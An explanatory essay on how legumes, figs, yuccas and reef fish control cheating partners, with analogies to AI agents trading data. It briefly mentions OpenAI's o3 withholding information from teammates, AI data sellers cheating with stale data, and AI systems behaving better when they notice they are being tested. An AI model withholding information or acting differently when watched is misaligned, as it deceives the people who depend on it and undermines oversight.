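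Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, compared the two methods in a relative of alfalfa. They gave some plants a non-fixing mutant, and gave others normal bacteria but kept them in argon. The nodules responded similarly to both. They turned pale because they contained less leghemoglobin, the pink protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. They also contained less sugar and less succinic acid, one of the organic acids that feed the bacteroids, though the drop in succinic acid was not statistically significant in argon. In the mutant nodules the team examined under the microscope, starch had built up in the plant's cells, which suggests that the plant was storing carbon instead of passing it on. Argon therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for cheating when studying the plant's response, although bacteria in argon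 don't save resources as cheaters do.

The *Medicago* nodules also made more of the proteins that plants use against disease. Yet most of the bacteria stayed alive, so the plant was holding them back more than killing them. Some of the change came from the bacteria themselves, which made less of the machinery for fixing nitrogen and more of the proteins they use when living free in the soil. Chen and colleagues think each side's withdrawal reinforces the other's. Heavy nitrogen fertiliser led to many of the same changes, so a plant that gets its nitrogen elsewhere cuts back even on bacteria that supply it well.

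Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, reject a simpler explanation in which the plant doesn't respond to nitrogen at all, and nodules that fix more of it draw in more carbon just because fixation uses a lot of energy. They reject it partly because this mechanism would also reward a strain that burned carbon on its own reproduction. The argon experiments also count against it, since nodules lost support even though nitrogenase was still using energy. Biologists still disagree about whether legumes evolved their response to nitrogen because of cheaters, but it lowers the cheaters' reproduction either way.

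### Peas cut off a mediocre strain when a better one is present

Mediocre strains are common in the field and strains that fix no nitrogen are rare, so Annet Westhoek, Laura Clark and colleagues engineered a strain of pea bacteria that fixed some nitrogen, but less than normal. The University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions that could help inform sustainable agriculture* (2021) describes how plants treated it when it was paired with other strains. When the other strain fixed nothing, the plant fully supported the mediocre strain, and its nodules grew large. When the other strain was really good, the plant cut the mediocre strain's carbon supply, and its nodules stayed small and white. Clark said the team had expected the plants to supply sugar in proportion to the nitrogen they received. The carbon supply dropped before the nodules differed in size, so the small size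 was a result of the cut.

Underwood and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same strains, which were genetically identical except in how much nitrogen they fixed. The mediocre strain fixed about 30% of the normal amount. Its nodules contained far fewer bacteroids, and smaller reproductive bacteria, when it shared a plant with the normal strain than when it shared one with the non-fixer. By day 35, the cells in its nodules were visibly breaking down on plants shared with the normal strain, while its nodules on plants shared with the non-fixer still looked healthy.

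Underwood and Poole tested how finely peas compare strains. They found that the mediocre strain fixed 43% as much nitrogen as the normal strain, more than previously estimated, and added a strain that fixed 67%. Peas made the 67% strain's nodules smaller when the normal strain was also present, but not when the 43% strain was. The 43% strain's nodules were smaller when it shared a plant with either better strain than when it was alone.

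They also asked whether a mediocre nodule could escape by growing far from good ones. They divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, and put one strain in each pot or both strains in both. The mediocre nodules were equally small in both arrangements, so the comparison must cover the whole root system. Each nodule could be responding to its own ammonia output and to a signal that reflects how much nitrogen the whole plant is getting, without any direct comparison between nodules. Nobody has identified that signal, though Underwood and Poole suggest a plant hormone.

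Being common protects a mediocre strain. When Underwood and Poole varied its share of the mixture from 10% to 90%, its nodules grew larger as they became more numerous, approaching the size of the good ones. This is probably because the few good nodules could not supply enough nitrogen on their own, so the plant had to keep feeding the mediocre ones too.

Other legumes may respond more gradually. Soybeans imposed partial sanctions on bacteria that fixed nitrogen at an intermediate rate, and Quides and colleagues concluded that *Lotus* adjusts its support continuously. Their evidence is weak. Each plant had only one strain, and although larger plants had more bacteria per nodule, that could also be because well-fed plants have more carbon to share. Plant size explained only about a fifth of the variation in bacterial numbers, and the relationship was not statistically significant in the greenhouse.

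### Two strains in one nodule

A cheater might escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a good strain. Underwood and colleagues examined 21 pea nodules that contained both the normal strain and the non-fixer, each labelled with its own fluorescent colour. Each infected plant cell holds only one strain, so the plant could starve only the cheater's cells, but it did not. The two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and their reproductive bacteria were about the same size. When infected cells began to burst, those holding either strain burst alike.

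The plant sanctioned most of these mixed nodules as whole units. On average they had fewer bacteroids than nodules of the normal strain and more than those of the non-fixer, which fits their intermediate output. Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule is not a very effective way to cheat. But inside the mixed nodules, the non-fixer had significantly more reproductive bacteria than the normal strain. The non-fixer lowers the nodule's carbon supply and takes a larger share of what remains, as the model predicts when relatedness is low. A buyer who sees only the combined output of several agents behind one account would have similar difficulty penalizing only those that don't contribute.

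The evidence is mixed, even for peas. Wendlandt, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Friends and Foes*, found that the fixing strain occupied more of the area inside mixed nodules than a non-fixing one did. Area can be misleading because it can appear different depending on the marker used. In the 2017 pea study, the fixing strain seemed to fill 31% of a mixed nodule with one marker and 75% with another. Wendlandt and colleagues avoided that error by swapping the colours between strains. However, their non-fixing strain also could not take up organic acids, the bacteria's main food in a nodule. It can reach similar densities on other food from the plant, but this difference makes it harder to be sure that the plant caused the fixing strain's advantage. In other legumes, some studies have found that the plant treats strains within a nodule separately, and others have not.

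### What makes the control work

The plant responds to the nitrogen it receives. Unlike the language models that played under reputation in *CoopEval*, it needs no record of how a strain behaved with other partners. But its response is delayed. Westhoek points out that bacteria supply nothing until they have been in the nodule for a few days, so even cheaters get some food during that time. An AI agent that buys data could accept the same kind of loss by starting new suppliers on small orders. It would still have to recognise bad service, which is harder for the agent than for the plant, because ammonia is the same whichever strain makes it, while an old hotel price looks just like a current one until a booking fails.

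The plant responds to how much nitrogen each supplier provides relative to the others, so it needs no fixed standard for how much is enough. It keeps a poor supplier unless a better one is available. A buyer could do this only by using several suppliers at once or by remembering what others had delivered for the same price. It would also share the pea's weakness, since a buyer that depends mostly on mediocre suppliers can't safely drop them all.

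Cutting off a nodule saves the plant carbon at once, so second-order free-riding does not arise. UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria* reports that in the soybean experiment, the nodules that fixed nitrogen grew more and so used more of the plant's resources, but not more relative to what they returned. However, control has some drawbacks. *Medicago* needs resources to make its defence proteins, and when aphids attacked Wendlandt and colleagues' peas, the plants stopped favouring the better strain inside mixed nodules. Plants that kept stricter control inside those nodules during the attack accumulated more of a virus that the aphids carry.

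Bacteria inside a nodule also can't move to another nodule or plant, and they return to the soil only when the nodule breaks down. If the plant cuts their supply, they lose most of what they could have gained from entering the root. An AI agent that loses one buyer can offer the same stale data to another within seconds, so it would lose much less from being cut off.

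## Did hosts evolve to sanction cheaters, and why do cheaters survive?

Legumes starve nodules that supply too little nitrogen, but they probably did not evolve this response to deter cheaters. The response looks more like a general tendency to put resources where they bring the most benefit. Fig trees are more likely to have evolved sanctions specifically against cheaters. The origin matters because a response with other uses can last when cheaters become rare, whereas one that uses up resources and only stops cheating may disappear, and cheaters can then come back.

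### Two explanations for the same response

Employers have a problem much like the host's because they often can't see how hard an employee works. The contract therefore has to make effort worthwhile, through pay that depends on results or the threat of a penalty. *Economic Contract Theory Tests Models of Mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) uses the economics of such contracts to distinguish between two explanations of why symbionts cooperate.

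They favour partner fidelity feedback, in which a healthier host automatically returns more to the symbionts that helped it. Under the alternative, which they call host sanctions, hosts evolved to punish cheaters even though doing so also harms the host. That is closer to what we have called punishment than to what biologists usually call a sanction. In Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack*, the biologist Megan Frederickson compares a cheater to infertile soil and a good partner to a patch of sunlight. On this view, the plant responds to its bacteria as it would to any other change in its surroundings.

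A made-up example shows how the explanations differ. Suppose a plant uses 5 units of carbon to maintain each nodule. Good bacteria return nitrogen worth 8 units, mild cheaters 6 and severe cheaters 2. If the plant keeps only nodules that give it a net gain, it will drop the severe cheaters, saving 3 units per nodule, but keep the mild cheaters, which still give it a net gain of 1 unit. If it punishes cheating, it will drop the mild cheaters too and lose that unit.

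The loss could benefit the plant only if it led to better bacteria in the future, and neighbouring plants would then share the benefit without having taken the loss. This is second-order free-riding again, and it makes it hard for natural selection to favour punishment that harms the punisher. In the coevolutionary model that Weyl and colleagues built, host sanctions, as they define them, were also unlikely to evolve from scratch.

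Both explanations require cheaters to suffer, so showing that they do can't settle the matter. A better test is to make the service unnecessary. Suppose the plant can now get the same nitrogen from the soil for 2 units of carbon. Even the good nodule is no longer worth its 5 units, so if the plant is responding through feedback, it should shut that nodule down, even though the bacteria are still fixing nitrogen. A response aimed at cheating would spare it. In *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl and colleagues point out that legumes do shut down nodules when they get enough nitrogen from the soil, even though the bacteria at first keep fixing it.

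An earlier soybean experiment by Toby Kiers and colleagues, recounted in *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (2020), fits this. Adding nitrate made nodules smaller and lowered the bacteria's reproduction whether or not the bacteria were supplying much nitrogen. The reduction was proportional, so the good nodules kept their relative advantage. Peas also behave like the plant that keeps any strain with a net benefit, since they support a mediocre strain until a better one is available.

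The evidence from yuccas supports the same conclusion. Yuccas seem to drop flowers with too many moth eggs in response to damage to the ovules, the parts that become seeds. The moth *Tegeticula cassandra* lays its eggs less than a millimetre below the surface and leaves the ovules intact, so its host plant can't limit the number of eggs this way, however many seeds the larvae go on to eat.

### What defenders of sanctions reply

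Kiers, Ford Denison and two other biologists objected in a 2011 reply to the contract paper that many hosts have several symbionts at once. The benefits of a healthier host then reach the cheaters too, which is the public goods problem again.

Weyl and colleagues accept the point but answer that plants are modular. A plant can withdraw resources from a single shoot, flower or root, so each nodule can receive its own feedback. The problem remains when good and bad symbionts share a module, as in mixed pea nodules. A yucca's response can still single out cheating moths if each one does enough damage by itself and honest moths mostly lay their eggs in other flowers.

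The other main objection is about what "sanctions" means. Kiers and her colleagues describe the plant's response as an efficient way to distribute resources, with the harm to poorly performing bacteria as a side effect. Weyl and colleagues agree with that description but call the response partner fidelity feedback. The defenders of sanctions had never claimed that the response must leave the plant worse off. *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues, 2002) describes a plant that gains by imposing sanctions. Jander and Herre (2016) define sanctions purely by their effect, as mechanisms that lower the fitness of uncooperative symbionts. They argue that such mechanisms seem necessary where a host has several symbionts, acquires them from its surroundings or deals with them only briefly.

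So the two sides disagree less about how soybeans work than the exchange suggests. A plant that moves carbon from poor nodules to good ones imposes sanctions in the ordinary sense, and it would do the same if no bacterium had ever cheated. The two sides still dispute whether cheaters helped shape this response or plants already had it.

Feedback alone can do a lot to stabilize cooperation when each host has one partner. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) simulated a plant and a fungus whose trade stayed stable with no other mechanism. In parts of the model, any change that hurt one partner also hurt the other. But this feedback was one-to-one, whereas in a root system full of competing strains, the losses a cheater causes fall mostly on others.

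### Payment by results or a separate penalty?

Someone designing a market for AI agents needs to know whether payment by results is enough to deter cheating or whether cheaters must also face a separate penalty. The designer doesn't need to know how sanctions evolved. In Denim and Tweed's *What keeps mutualists honest* (2010), the biologist Jeremy Yoder summarizes the feedback view, in which the prospect of smaller rewards keeps partners honest without any threat of punishment. For agents, that would mean a buyer pays for good data but not for bad data.

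This arrangement is attractive because it deters cheating even when nobody is trying to. The buyer refuses to pay only to avoid wasting money. But it works only if the buyer can tell one supplier's results from another's, as a plant can with separate nodules, and if the payment a supplier could lose is large enough to deter cheating, given the chance of getting caught.

Suppose a seller charges 5 cents for a set of hotel prices and saves 1 cent by sending old ones, and the buyer withholds payment when it detects this. If the buyer detects half of the bad deliveries, the seller loses 2.5 cents on each one on average, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the buyer detects only one in ten, the average loss is half a cent, which is less than the 1 cent saved. To deter the seller, the penalty for each detected delivery would then have to be more than 10 cents, so the seller would also need to face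 a fine or lose future orders.

Payment by results also doesn't protect honest suppliers when buyers stop needing their service. If hotels start to publish their prices for free, honest and cheating sellers of that information both lose their customers, just as good bacteria lose their host plant's support when a farmer spreads fertiliser. That may be efficient, but a seller who expects it has less reason to build a good service.

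### How common are true cheaters?

In 2013 Frederickson reviewed the three partnerships that biologists most often cite as examples of sanctions: yuccas and moths, figs and wasps, and legumes and rhizobia. She concluded that cheaters were too rare in these partnerships to have driven the evolution of sanctions. Hosts might instead have adapted to partners that varied in quality for reasons other than cheating, or they might have had the response before any cheaters appeared.

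The answer depends largely on what counts as cheating. Emily Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaters must prosper*, argue for a strict definition based on relative fitness. A symbiont cheats only if its behaviour gives it more descendants than the average for its population and leaves its host worse off than the average host. The definition is strict because only such a symbiont threatens the partnership. A strain that gives little and reproduces poorly will die out even if the host does not sanction it.

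Many supposed cheaters fail this test or haven't been studied enough to tell. The soybean bacteria deprived of nitrogen gas gave the plant less but gained nothing by it. A mediocre pea strain does worse than a good one when the two share a plant in separate nodules. The best candidate for a real cheater in the pea experiments is the non-fixing strain in mixed nodules, which had more reproductive bacteria than the strain sharing its nodule. A full test would also have to follow both strains back into the soil.

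The definition is useful for AI agents because it separates cheats from faulty software. An agent that loses customers because a broken update script makes it send stale data is not a cheat and needs repair. OpenAI's o3 would not count as a cheater either, because it withheld information from its teammates when it would have lost nothing by sending it. A penalty designed to remove the gain from cheating would not have fit this case, since o3 gained nothing by withholding.

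Some true cheaters can last. On some fig trees, certain wasps lay eggs but do not pollinate. *Diversity and metabolic potentials of microbial communities* (2022) compared the genomes of cheating and pollinating wasps that live on the same species of fig. It found that the two are sister species that have diverged a long way and show no sign of interbreeding. These results fit a history in which some descendants of a pollinating wasp stopped pollinating, without destroying the partnership between fig and pollinator.

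Cheaters may be rare today because sanctions work, so their rarity is weak evidence of how common cheating was when sanctions evolved. But if cheating hardly ever happens, it is unclear why hosts would keep putting resources into a defence against it.

### Why choosiness can destroy itself

Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, modelled this problem. Earlier theory had asked whether choosy hosts make symbionts cooperate. They let the hosts' choosiness evolve at the same time. Each host invests an amount *a* in its symbionts, between 0 and 1, and has a level of choosiness *c*. Its fitness is

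(1 − a) + x × y × a × b̄(c) − g × c.

The first term is what the host keeps for itself. The second is its return from the partnership, where *x* and *y* measure how much each side benefits from the other, and *b̄(c)* is the average contribution of its symbionts after it has chosen among them. The last term is what the host loses by choosing. A symbiont that contributes *b* receives support in proportion to *e* raised to the power *bc*. At a choosiness of 1, a full contributor gets 2.7 times as much support as a symbiont that contributes nothing. At 3, the highest level in the model, it gets 20 times as much.

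The table shows what choosing is worth when the host invests fully and has a choosiness of 1, and every symbiont contributes either fully or not at all. It uses the values from the main simulations (*x* = *y* = 5 and *g* = 0.1).

| Symbionts that contribute nothing | Host's gain from choosing | Cost of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.78 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

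When half the symbionts are cheaters, hosts gain much more from choosing between symbionts than they lose by it. Choosy hosts spread, and because they give more to good symbionts, cheaters become rarer, which makes choosing less valuable. Once fewer than about 0.6% of symbionts are cheaters, a host that doesn't choose gets nearly the same service without the burden of choosing. Hosts that don't choose then spread, cheaters lose their disadvantage, and cooperation collapses, first among the symbionts and then among the hosts.

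Cooperation can collapse even when choosing partners lowers hosts' fitness only slightly. In the simulation that collapsed, choosing never lowered the hosts' average fitness by more than 5%, and the reduction was below 2% when cooperation among the symbionts disappeared. Biologists have seldom measured how much choosiness lowers the fitness of real hosts, so it is hard to say how many partnerships are at risk.

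In Foster and Kokko's model, a steady supply of bad partners kept cooperation from collapsing. Some symbionts arrived in each generation from an outside population with the original mix of good and bad. When one symbiont in 100,000 was an immigrant, cooperation collapsed. At one in 10,000, the hosts' choosiness and cooperation rose and fell in cycles. At one in 100, both were stable. Mutation had the same effect as immigration if it regularly made some symbionts less cooperative. In these cases, cheaters survived despite the hosts' choosiness, and their presence kept it from disappearing.

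Fungus-growing ants may be a real example. Workers spend time and energy tending their own fungus and keeping out foreign strains, and the effort stays worthwhile because a specialist parasite can destroy a badly tended garden. Hosts also don't all have to be equally careful. *The Coexistence of Hosts with Different Abilities to Discriminate against Cheater Partners* (Steidinger and Bever, 2014) uses game theory to examine how hosts that discriminate strongly against cheaters can live alongside hosts that discriminate less.

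Foster and Kokko's argument applies only when choosiness reduces a host's fitness if all its partners cooperate, so it matters in practice how sanctions originated. If a legume moves carbon between nodules by the same means it uses to respond to damaged roots or patches of poor soil, the response stays useful even when every bacterium cooperates, whereas a defence used only against cheaters does not.

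Most checks on AI agents are the costly kind. Suppose it costs a buyer 1 cent to check a delivery, and catching a bad one saves 20 cents. Checking pays only while more than one delivery in 20 is bad. If cheating falls below that rate, owners who watch their spending will check less, and if it rises above, they will check more, so it will tend to stay near 5%. Larger fines wouldn't change that rate in this simple example, because owners would need fewer checks to deter the same amount of cheating and would cut back. Cheaper checks would lower it. A platform could also imitate the immigrants in the model by planting a few bad deliveries and rewarding the buyers who find them.

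### Fertilised clover

The best-studied case of a partnership getting worse comes from the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, where one plot in each of six pairs has received nitrogen fertiliser at farm levels since 1989. After about two decades, Dylan Weese and colleagues isolated rhizobia from the plots and gave them to clover plants. In 2015 they reported that plants given rhizobia from the fertilised plots grew 17–30% less than plants given rhizobia from the unfertilised plots. *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen-fixing rhizobia* (Gordon, Klinger and colleagues, 2016) examines the genetics of 63 strains from that work and describes the change as the evolution of less-mutualistic rhizobia.

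Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, returned to the plots after 33 years of fertilisation. They took 48 soil cores, mixed samples of them with liquid, and added the mixtures to pots that each held one seedling of white or alsike clover. None of the plants received nitrogen fertiliser in the greenhouse. After eight weeks, those given soil from the fertilised plots had grown 55% less above ground.

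The researchers found two changes in the bacteria. The type that clover mostly relies on was about a third as common in the fertilised field soil, and some plants formed no nodules. In the nodules that did form, a low-quality version of the genes for the partnership was more than 28 times as common. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to each change, but that division is uncertain. Scarcity had the larger estimated effect (0.44 standard deviations of plant growth, against 0.25 for the poorer genes), and the effect of the genes narrowly missed statistical significance in that analysis. But the difference between the two effects was not significant either.

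The experiment can't show that fertilised clover stopped sanctioning its bacteria. Bedwell and colleagues list weaker sanctions as one possible cause of the partnership's decline, along with competition from plants that make better use of free nitrogen and competition among the rhizobia themselves. Models published by West and colleagues in 2002 predict that soil nitrogen should hardly affect how much nitrogen the bacteria evolve to fix, as long as plants keep sanctioning even moderately poor strains. Another field study found that crop management had little effect on the partnership, though the treatments changed several soil properties besides nitrogen. The Michigan plots are good evidence that a partnership can deteriorate within decades when one side can get the service elsewhere, but weaker evidence about why this happens.

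### Modern soybeans

Plant breeding gives more direct evidence about the host. In 2007 Kiers and colleagues reported growing six soybean varieties, representing 60 years of breeding, with a mixture of effective and ineffective rhizobia. According to *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, the newer varieties yielded less seed with this mixture than the older ones did. The older ones also came closer to what they could achieve with effective rhizobia.

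The likely explanation is that breeders select plants in nitrogen-rich soil, where a plant that tolerates bad bacteria loses little. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* (2020) adds another possibility, that breeders favoured some other trait that happens to go with poor control of bacteria. In either case, nobody chose to remove the control, which could disappear because no one was selecting for it. Six varieties is a small sample, though, and we can't tell from seed yield alone whether the newer plants let in more bad bacteria or fed them for longer.

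### Figs and their wasps

The strongest evidence that hosts evolved sanctions against cheating comes from figs. A fig is a closed cluster of tiny flowers. Female wasps crawl inside, pollinate some flowers and lay eggs in others, where the larvae develop in place of seeds. In some species the wasps pollinate actively: they gather pollen and deposit it on the flowers, which takes time and energy. In other species the pollen sticks to their bodies, so a wasp would save nothing by not pollinating.

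In a 2010 study of six pairs of fig and wasp species, Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre compared how many offspring wasps had with and without pollen. In every actively pollinated species, the wasps without pollen had fewer offspring, because the trees dropped unpollinated figs or fewer young wasps developed in them. In the passively pollinated species, wasps without pollen had as many offspring as those with it. When Jandér and Herre checked wild wasps, they found individuals without pollen only among the actively pollinating species. These cheaters were more common where the host's sanctions were weaker.

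This counts against the view that the response is just a general one to bad investments. An unpollinated fig produces no seeds in either group, so all the trees would save resources by dropping it, but only the species whose wasps could gain by cheating impose a loss. However, the passively pollinated species belong to an older branch of the fig family tree and may differ in other ways. The link between weak sanctions and cheating is based on only a few species and could run in either direction. Weak sanctions may let cheaters spread, or trees with few cooperative wasps may lose too much by dropping many figs.

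### When control lapses

Control seems to have weakened in clover and soybeans after fertiliser made the bacteria's service less necessary. Foster and Kokko's hosts still needed the service, but lost control because cheating had become too rare for choosing to be worthwhile. Owners of AI agents could face either situation. A travel company that starts to collect its own hotel prices has little reason to keep checking the ones it buys. Another company may still buy all its prices but stop checking them because every delivery for a year has been correct. The second company is in more danger because its bookings still depend on the unchecked data.

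## How do reef fish keep cleaner fish from biting?

Reef fish keep cleaner fish from biting them mainly by swimming off to another cleaner or chasing the one that bit them. Experiments show that cleaners learn from both responses to bite less. In one respect cleaner fish are a better model for AI agents than root bacteria are, because a cleaner that loses one client can soon serve another.

### Parasites or mucus

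The best-studied cleaner is the cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus*, which lives on coral reefs in a small territory called a cleaning station. Other fish, called clients, visit the station and often spread their fins to invite an inspection. The cleaner picks parasites off their skin and eats them. Bshary and Noë report in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* (2023) that clients also benefit, growing larger and being less anaemic when they have access to a cleaner.

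But cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin and scales. Clients usually jolt when a cleaner bites off mucus, so researchers count jolts to estimate how often cleaners bite. Most clients eat plankton or algae and cannot exploit the cleaner in return, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both partners can defect, does not fit. Clients that eat other fish are exceptions because they could eat the cleaner, and cleaners almost never bite them.

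A bitten client's response depends on how many cleaning stations it can reach. *Visitors* roam over larger areas and can choose between two or more. If a cleaner bites them or keeps them waiting, they tend to go elsewhere for their next inspection, which is called partner choice. *Residents* can reach only one station, and they punish the cleaner by chasing it. When the two next meet, the cleaner seldom bites and often massages the client with its fins, which lowers the client's stress hormones. Residents get no worse service than visitors of the same size, although supply and demand alone would give them the worst because they have nowhere else to go. Bshary and Noë attribute this result to the chasing.

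The biologists Redouan Bshary and Ronald Noë disagree about whether a bite is cheating. Bshary says it is, because it benefits the cleaner and harms the client. Noë sees it as an attempt to get the best terms the market allows. A bite does resemble an open overcharge in one way, since the client feels it at once.

### Plates on levers

Watching fish on a reef cannot prove that chasing or leaving improves the service, because clients that respond differently may also differ in other ways. Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, therefore replaced the clients with plastic plates. They caught 24 cleaners on the Great Barrier Reef and offered them plates with seven pieces of prawn to stand for mucus and seven pieces of a fish-flake mixture, which the cleaners liked less, to stand for parasites. Initially, 91% of the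 first seven items the cleaners ate were prawn.

The researchers then trained three groups of eight fish. In the first group, the plate did not react to what the fish ate. In the second, an experimenter used a lever to pull the plate away as soon as the fish ate prawn, and put it back a minute later. In the third, the experimenter instead chased the fish with the plate for a second or two. In the last two groups, eating a second piece of prawn ended the trial. After six trials, every fish received a plate that did not react. The first group now typically ate all the prawn before touching the flakes. The other two groups ate significantly less prawn than they had before the training.

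The experiment is small, and it isolates the effect of leaving better than the effect of chasing. The plate that chased the fish also disappeared after the second piece of prawn, so the lost food may explain some of the effect in that group. But on the reef, a chase also ends the visit, so real cleaners are chased and lose food at the same time.

### When leaving is a threat

The threat of leaving works only if the client can afford to go and the cleaner loses something when it does. Johnstone and Bshary, in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (2008), modelled both conditions. In their model, a client that stays for a time *t* gains

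1 − e^(−t/k) − xt.

The first part, 1 − e^(−t/k), is the benefit of losing parasites. It grows quickly at first and then levels off as the parasites run out, more slowly when *k* is larger. The second part is the harm from bites, where *x* is the rate of biting. The cleaner gets the same benefit from the parasites, plus *cxt* from the bites, where *c* is its gain per unit of harm.

A client does best to stay until another moment with this cleaner would bring it less than it earns on average, counting the time it spends looking for cleaners. Call that average *w*. It is higher when clients can find another cleaner quickly. If *k* is 1, the client should leave at

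t = ln(1/(x + w)).

The table uses two made-up values of *w* to show how much food a cleaner gets from one visit when *c* is also 1.

| Rate of biting | Client finds another cleaner easily (w = 0.4) | Client finds another cleaner with difficulty (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

When the client has good alternatives, biting shortens the visit so much that the cleaner gets less food. When its alternatives are poor, the client tolerates some biting, and the cleaner does best to bite at a rate of about 0.1.

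This calculation leaves out the cleaner's own alternatives. In the full model, both sides search for new partners, and how long that takes depends on how many cleaners and clients there are. If cleaners are scarce, biting increases because a bitten client takes a long time to replace its cleaner and the cleaner replaces the client quickly. If clients are scarce and bites are not too rewarding, cleaners do best not to bite at all.

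The client must also be physically able to leave. If the cleaner can follow it or block its way, biting increases, and beyond a certain point the client would be better off without any cleaning. A slow, clumsy pufferfish may be a real example. According to Bshary and Noë, it jolted at almost every touch in every observed interaction with an adult cleaner, and it avoids adult cleaners when it can. A company whose booking software accepts only one supplier's data format is in a similar position. Even if there are many other suppliers, it can't switch quickly enough to make the threat of leaving credible.

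### Busy cleaners do not always bite more

The model predicts that scarce cleaners will bite more, as a seller in high demand can raise its price, but a field experiment did not find this. When researchers removed half the cleaners from a reef, clients jolted no more often than before, according to *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025). The remaining cleaners did not spend more time cleaning, so clients got less cleaning, but its quality did not fall. The clients' blood showed signs of anaemia, probably from the extra parasites.

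One explanation is that a cleaner in demand is well fed, so another bite of mucus is worth little to it but can still provoke a chase or drive the client away. Triki and colleagues tested this with records of 16 cleaners in the Red Sea. After a cleaner had served at least three visitors in a row, for a minute or more in total, the next resident jolted less than residents usually did. In three laboratory experiments with real clients, cleaners that had just eaten also caused fewer jolts than cleaners that had not eaten since the previous afternoon, although one client species, a damselfish, showed no clear effect.

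Well-fed cleaners resisted prawn better than hungry ones in one experiment with plates and worse in another, and a third showed no clear difference. In a fourth, the researchers varied the share of flakes in the less popular food. Well-fed cleaners gave in to the prawn more than hungry ones did when the share was 40%, which made the alternative especially unattractive, but hunger made no significant difference when it was 10%. Being well fed therefore seems to make cleaners more cooperative only when the temptation is mild, and even then not reliably.

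This restraint is unlikely to carry over to AI agents that earn money. A fish gets full, but a seller's thousandth payment of five cents is worth as much as its first, so a data seller with more customers than it can serve has little reason to become more honest.

### Fewer bites as the visit goes on

Supply and demand can explain the average amount of biting, but not how it changes during a single visit. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, found that cleaners bite less as a visit goes on. If a cleaner treated its client simply as a patch of food, it would bite more as the parasites ran out, to eat the client's mucus instead.

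In this model, each client arrives with a need for cleaning, *k*, that the cleaner cannot see. After a time *t*, further cleaning is worth *k* − *t* to the client. The client leaves once the biting rate exceeds that value. A client with a need of 0.7 tolerates a biting rate of up to 0.6 at time 0.1, but only 0.2 at time 0.5. The cleaner therefore does best to bite more at the start and then hold back. Some clients need so little cleaning that the early bites would outweigh the benefit, so they stay away.

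The researchers filmed two species of cleaner around the Pacific island of Moorea and selected visits with at least two jolts. In *L. dimidiatus*, the time between the first and second jolts was 38% longer than the time before the first. In *L. bicolor*, a related cleaner that roams instead of keeping a station, it was 89% longer. In the laboratory, a plate had a 50% chance of disappearing each time the fish ate prawn, and both species ate more flakes between the first and second pieces of prawn than before the first. Some of that increase may be because less prawn was left, but the reef results show a similar pattern.

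People who play a repeated dilemma with a known end usually cooperate less as the end approaches. In the model, cleaners differ because the client can leave at any moment and becomes more willing to do so. Expecting to meet the client again probably doesn't explain the difference, because *L. bicolor* also held back, though it often doesn't meet the same clients again. An AI buyer could gain similar control by taking a large data set in parts and paying for each separately. If the model applied, the seller would be most likely to cheat on the early parts, while the buyer still needed most of the data.

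### Clients that watch

Clients near a station can also see how the cleaner treats others. *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2006) tested whether clients use this information and whether cleaners adjust to it.

In the first test, researchers put a client in the middle of an aquarium, with a cleaner on either side behind a one-way mirror. Each cleaner had a model client, but only one model had prawn on it. The cleaner with the prawn spent an average of 250 seconds with its model, against 20 seconds for the other. In two runs of 14 clients each, a year apart, the clients spent significantly more than half their time near the cleaner that was busy with its model. The other cleaner was inactive but did not bite, so the test shows that clients prefer a cleaner they see working, but not that they avoid one that cheats. Observations on the reef provide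 some evidence of avoidance, since clients almost always invite an inspection after seeing a visit end peacefully and do so least often after seeing one end in conflict.

In the second test, each cleaner faced two plates, each with two flake items and two pieces of prawn. For 12 cleaners, eating prawn removed only the plate it came from. For another 12, it removed both plates, as if the second client had seen the bite and left. A cleaner in this second group could eat at most three items if it took prawn from the first plate, but five if it ate only the flakes there and moved on. The median cleaner in this group left the first plate's prawn alone in 7 of 20 rounds, compared with 1.5 rounds in the other group. These cleaners had learned to avoid the prawn more often when eating it would remove the second plate, but they still lost that plate in most rounds.

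Good behaviour in front of an audience is weak evidence of good behaviour when nobody is watching, and this also applies to AI systems that notice when they are being tested.

### Cleaners that exploit a good reputation

Some cleaners take advantage of clients that watch them. In 1999, Redouan Bshary screened 47 adult cleaners in the Egyptian Red Sea and found five that bit unusually often. Clients jolted about five times as often with these cleaners as with 11 ordinary ones.

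The biting cleaners treated small residents very differently, only stroking them with their fins in about half of their meetings. Ordinary cleaners did this in about a tenth. A cleaner cannot eat while it strokes a client, but it gives up little food because small fish carry few parasites and little mucus. Larger clients nearby see a peaceful visit and may approach. After a visit that consisted only of stroking, the next visit ended after a jolt 70% of the time, compared with the 55% expected by chance.

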